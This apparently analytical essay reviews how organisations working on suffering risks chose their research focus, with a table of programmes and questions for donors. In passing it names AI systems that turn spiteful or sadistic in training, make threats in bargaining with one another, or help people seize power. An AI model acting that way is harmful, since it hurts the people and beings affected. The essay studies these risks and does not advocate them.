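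The argument is convincing for near misses, spite in AI systems and bargaining between them. It doesn't apply to measures that work through public values or politics. Gloor himself thought values and politics might be easier to influence and the work might need less technical training, but that it would have lasting effects only if humanity stays in control. So an organisation has to choose which route to s-risks to address before asking who has the right skills. If alignment researchers do most of the work, they will naturally favour routes that involve AI training.

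Taylor's departure shows why motivation matters. She had the technical skills the center needed but doesn't hold a suffering-focused view, and she said ethical differences with the center were a large part of why she left. She expected to do more good working on other long-term problems, though she planned to stay in touch with people working on s-risks. One case is weak evidence, but an organisation that recruits for technical skill alone should expect to lose some people over such differences.

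### Other organisations

The Center for Reducing Suffering, where Baumann has worked, concentrates on values, political institutions and risk factors. This fits its argument against focusing on a few scenarios. It hasn't specialised in any one type of suffering risk from Baumann's typology.

Forethought works on several problems that overlap with s-risks. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million to continue work against coups that use AI, investigate new areas such as digital rights and space governance, and build the field. The money would fund an expanded budget until June 2027, so the sum isn't directly comparable with the $400,000 that the Center on Long-Term Risk sought for 2026. Forethought also has reasons for this work that don't depend on s-risks, since a coup that installed a dictator for life would be a disaster even if it didn't lead to suffering on a cosmic scale.

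Other groups study which beings can suffer. Rethink Priorities developed the Digital Consciousness Model, and New York University's Center for Minds, Ethics, and Policy hosted a workshop for it. The Wild Animal Initiative studies the welfare of animals in nature. It has received a grant from the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund and published a post on designing help for wild animals with the long term in mind.

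| Programme | Main class | What it might help to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk, conflict (2020) | Agential | Threats and failed bargaining between AI systems |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, malevolence (2021) | Agential | Cruel people in power, and AI systems that prefer suffering |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, measurement (2024) | Agential | AI systems with traits that escalate conflict |
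| Center on Long-Term Risk, personas (since 2025) | Agential | AI systems that become spiteful, sadistic or punitive in training |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, safe Pareto improvements (since 2025) | Agential | The worst results of failed bargaining |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | All three | Indifference, polarisation and weak institutions |
| Forethought, coups | Mostly agential | Seizures of power with the help of AI |
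| Forethought, digital rights | Mostly incidental | Profitable or careless mistreatment of digital minds |
| Rethink Priorities and New York University, digital minds | Mostly incidental | Failure to notice that software can suffer |
| Wild Animal Initiative | Natural, some incidental | Neglect of wild animals, or their careless spread |

### How far the typology drove these choices

The Center on Long-Term Risk has argued fairly consistently for working on agential s-risks as a class. The typology explains little else about its choices. It doesn't help in choosing between threats and sadism, for example, because both are agential. In 2025, the center chose between the candidates using practical criteria. It isn't obvious that any of those criteria would have favoured a different choice if incidental s-risks had been shown to be twice as likely as the center believed.

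Practical criteria are reasonable because a team's skills and contacts affect how much suffering a year of its work can remove. But earlier choices create some of these advantages. An organisation that decides to study conflict hires people who know game theory and machine learning, and the next agenda in the same class then suits those people best. If the center had hired economists and animal scientists in 2020, "team fit" might have favoured digital labour. The team's present skills are a good reason to continue its work, but they don't show that the original choice of class was right.

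Being legible to AI companies also has a drawback. Companies are most likely to adopt research that solves a problem they already have, and they already want models that don't turn hostile to customers. The more they want the work, the more likely they are to do it without the center. They may give less attention to sadism and punitiveness, which rarely cause commercial trouble in current models, so the narrower focus of 2026 could make the center's contribution harder to replace.

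### What gets little work

The largest gap is in incidental s-risks. Several groups study whether software could be conscious, but no programme in the table is mainly about whether digital workers that don't suffer would cost more than ones that do, or who could enforce a rule against the suffering. If software turns out to be sentient, the answers to those questions will determine whether the discovery changes how it is treated.

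Near misses have no research programme of their own either. In 2019 the center listed them as important but outside its agenda. Research on personas may help when a model becomes malicious by accident, but it wouldn't identify a well-meaning system that mistakes pain for joy.

The center also gives malevolent and fanatical people less attention than it planned in 2021, since neither of its current agendas is about them. Forethought's work on coups could keep some of them from taking power by force, but it wouldn't stop one who wins an election. Natural s-risks get the least work, which is easier to defend because nobody can reach the victims.

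### Questions to ask a programme

An outsider can't check most of the technical claims in this field, but can ask how an organisation arrived at its focus:

1. *What would I have to believe to support this?* The Center on Long-Term Risk gave donors a good answer for 2020. They should care about the long-term future, have some reason to give s-risks priority, and trust its strategy, which meant for instance putting at least a 5 to 10 per cent chance on transformative AI within 20 years. It advised people who disagreed to give elsewhere.
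2. *Which other classes did you consider, and why did they lose?* "Conflict is important" doesn't answer this. A rough estimate for digital labour, even a bad one, would give critics something to correct.
3. *Which of your reasons would still hold with a different team?* If the only ones left concern suffering, they should be strong enough to justify hiring for this problem and not another.
4. *What result would make you stop?* DiGiovanni says that if tests of current models prove uninformative, he will put more effort into theory and into preparing AI systems to help with the research. That is a reason to change methods. It would also help to know what would make the center give up on safe Pareto improvements altogether.
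5. *Who would do this if you didn't?* For general work on misaligned personas, the answer now includes OpenAI and Anthropic.
6. *Can anyone outside check your reasoning about harm?* The center has a research stream on when its measures might backfire and when it is safe to use them, but much of that research isn't public. Some secrecy may be justified when a paper could give ideas to extortionists. In that case, the organisation could show the work to a few critics who don't share its priorities and publish their verdict.
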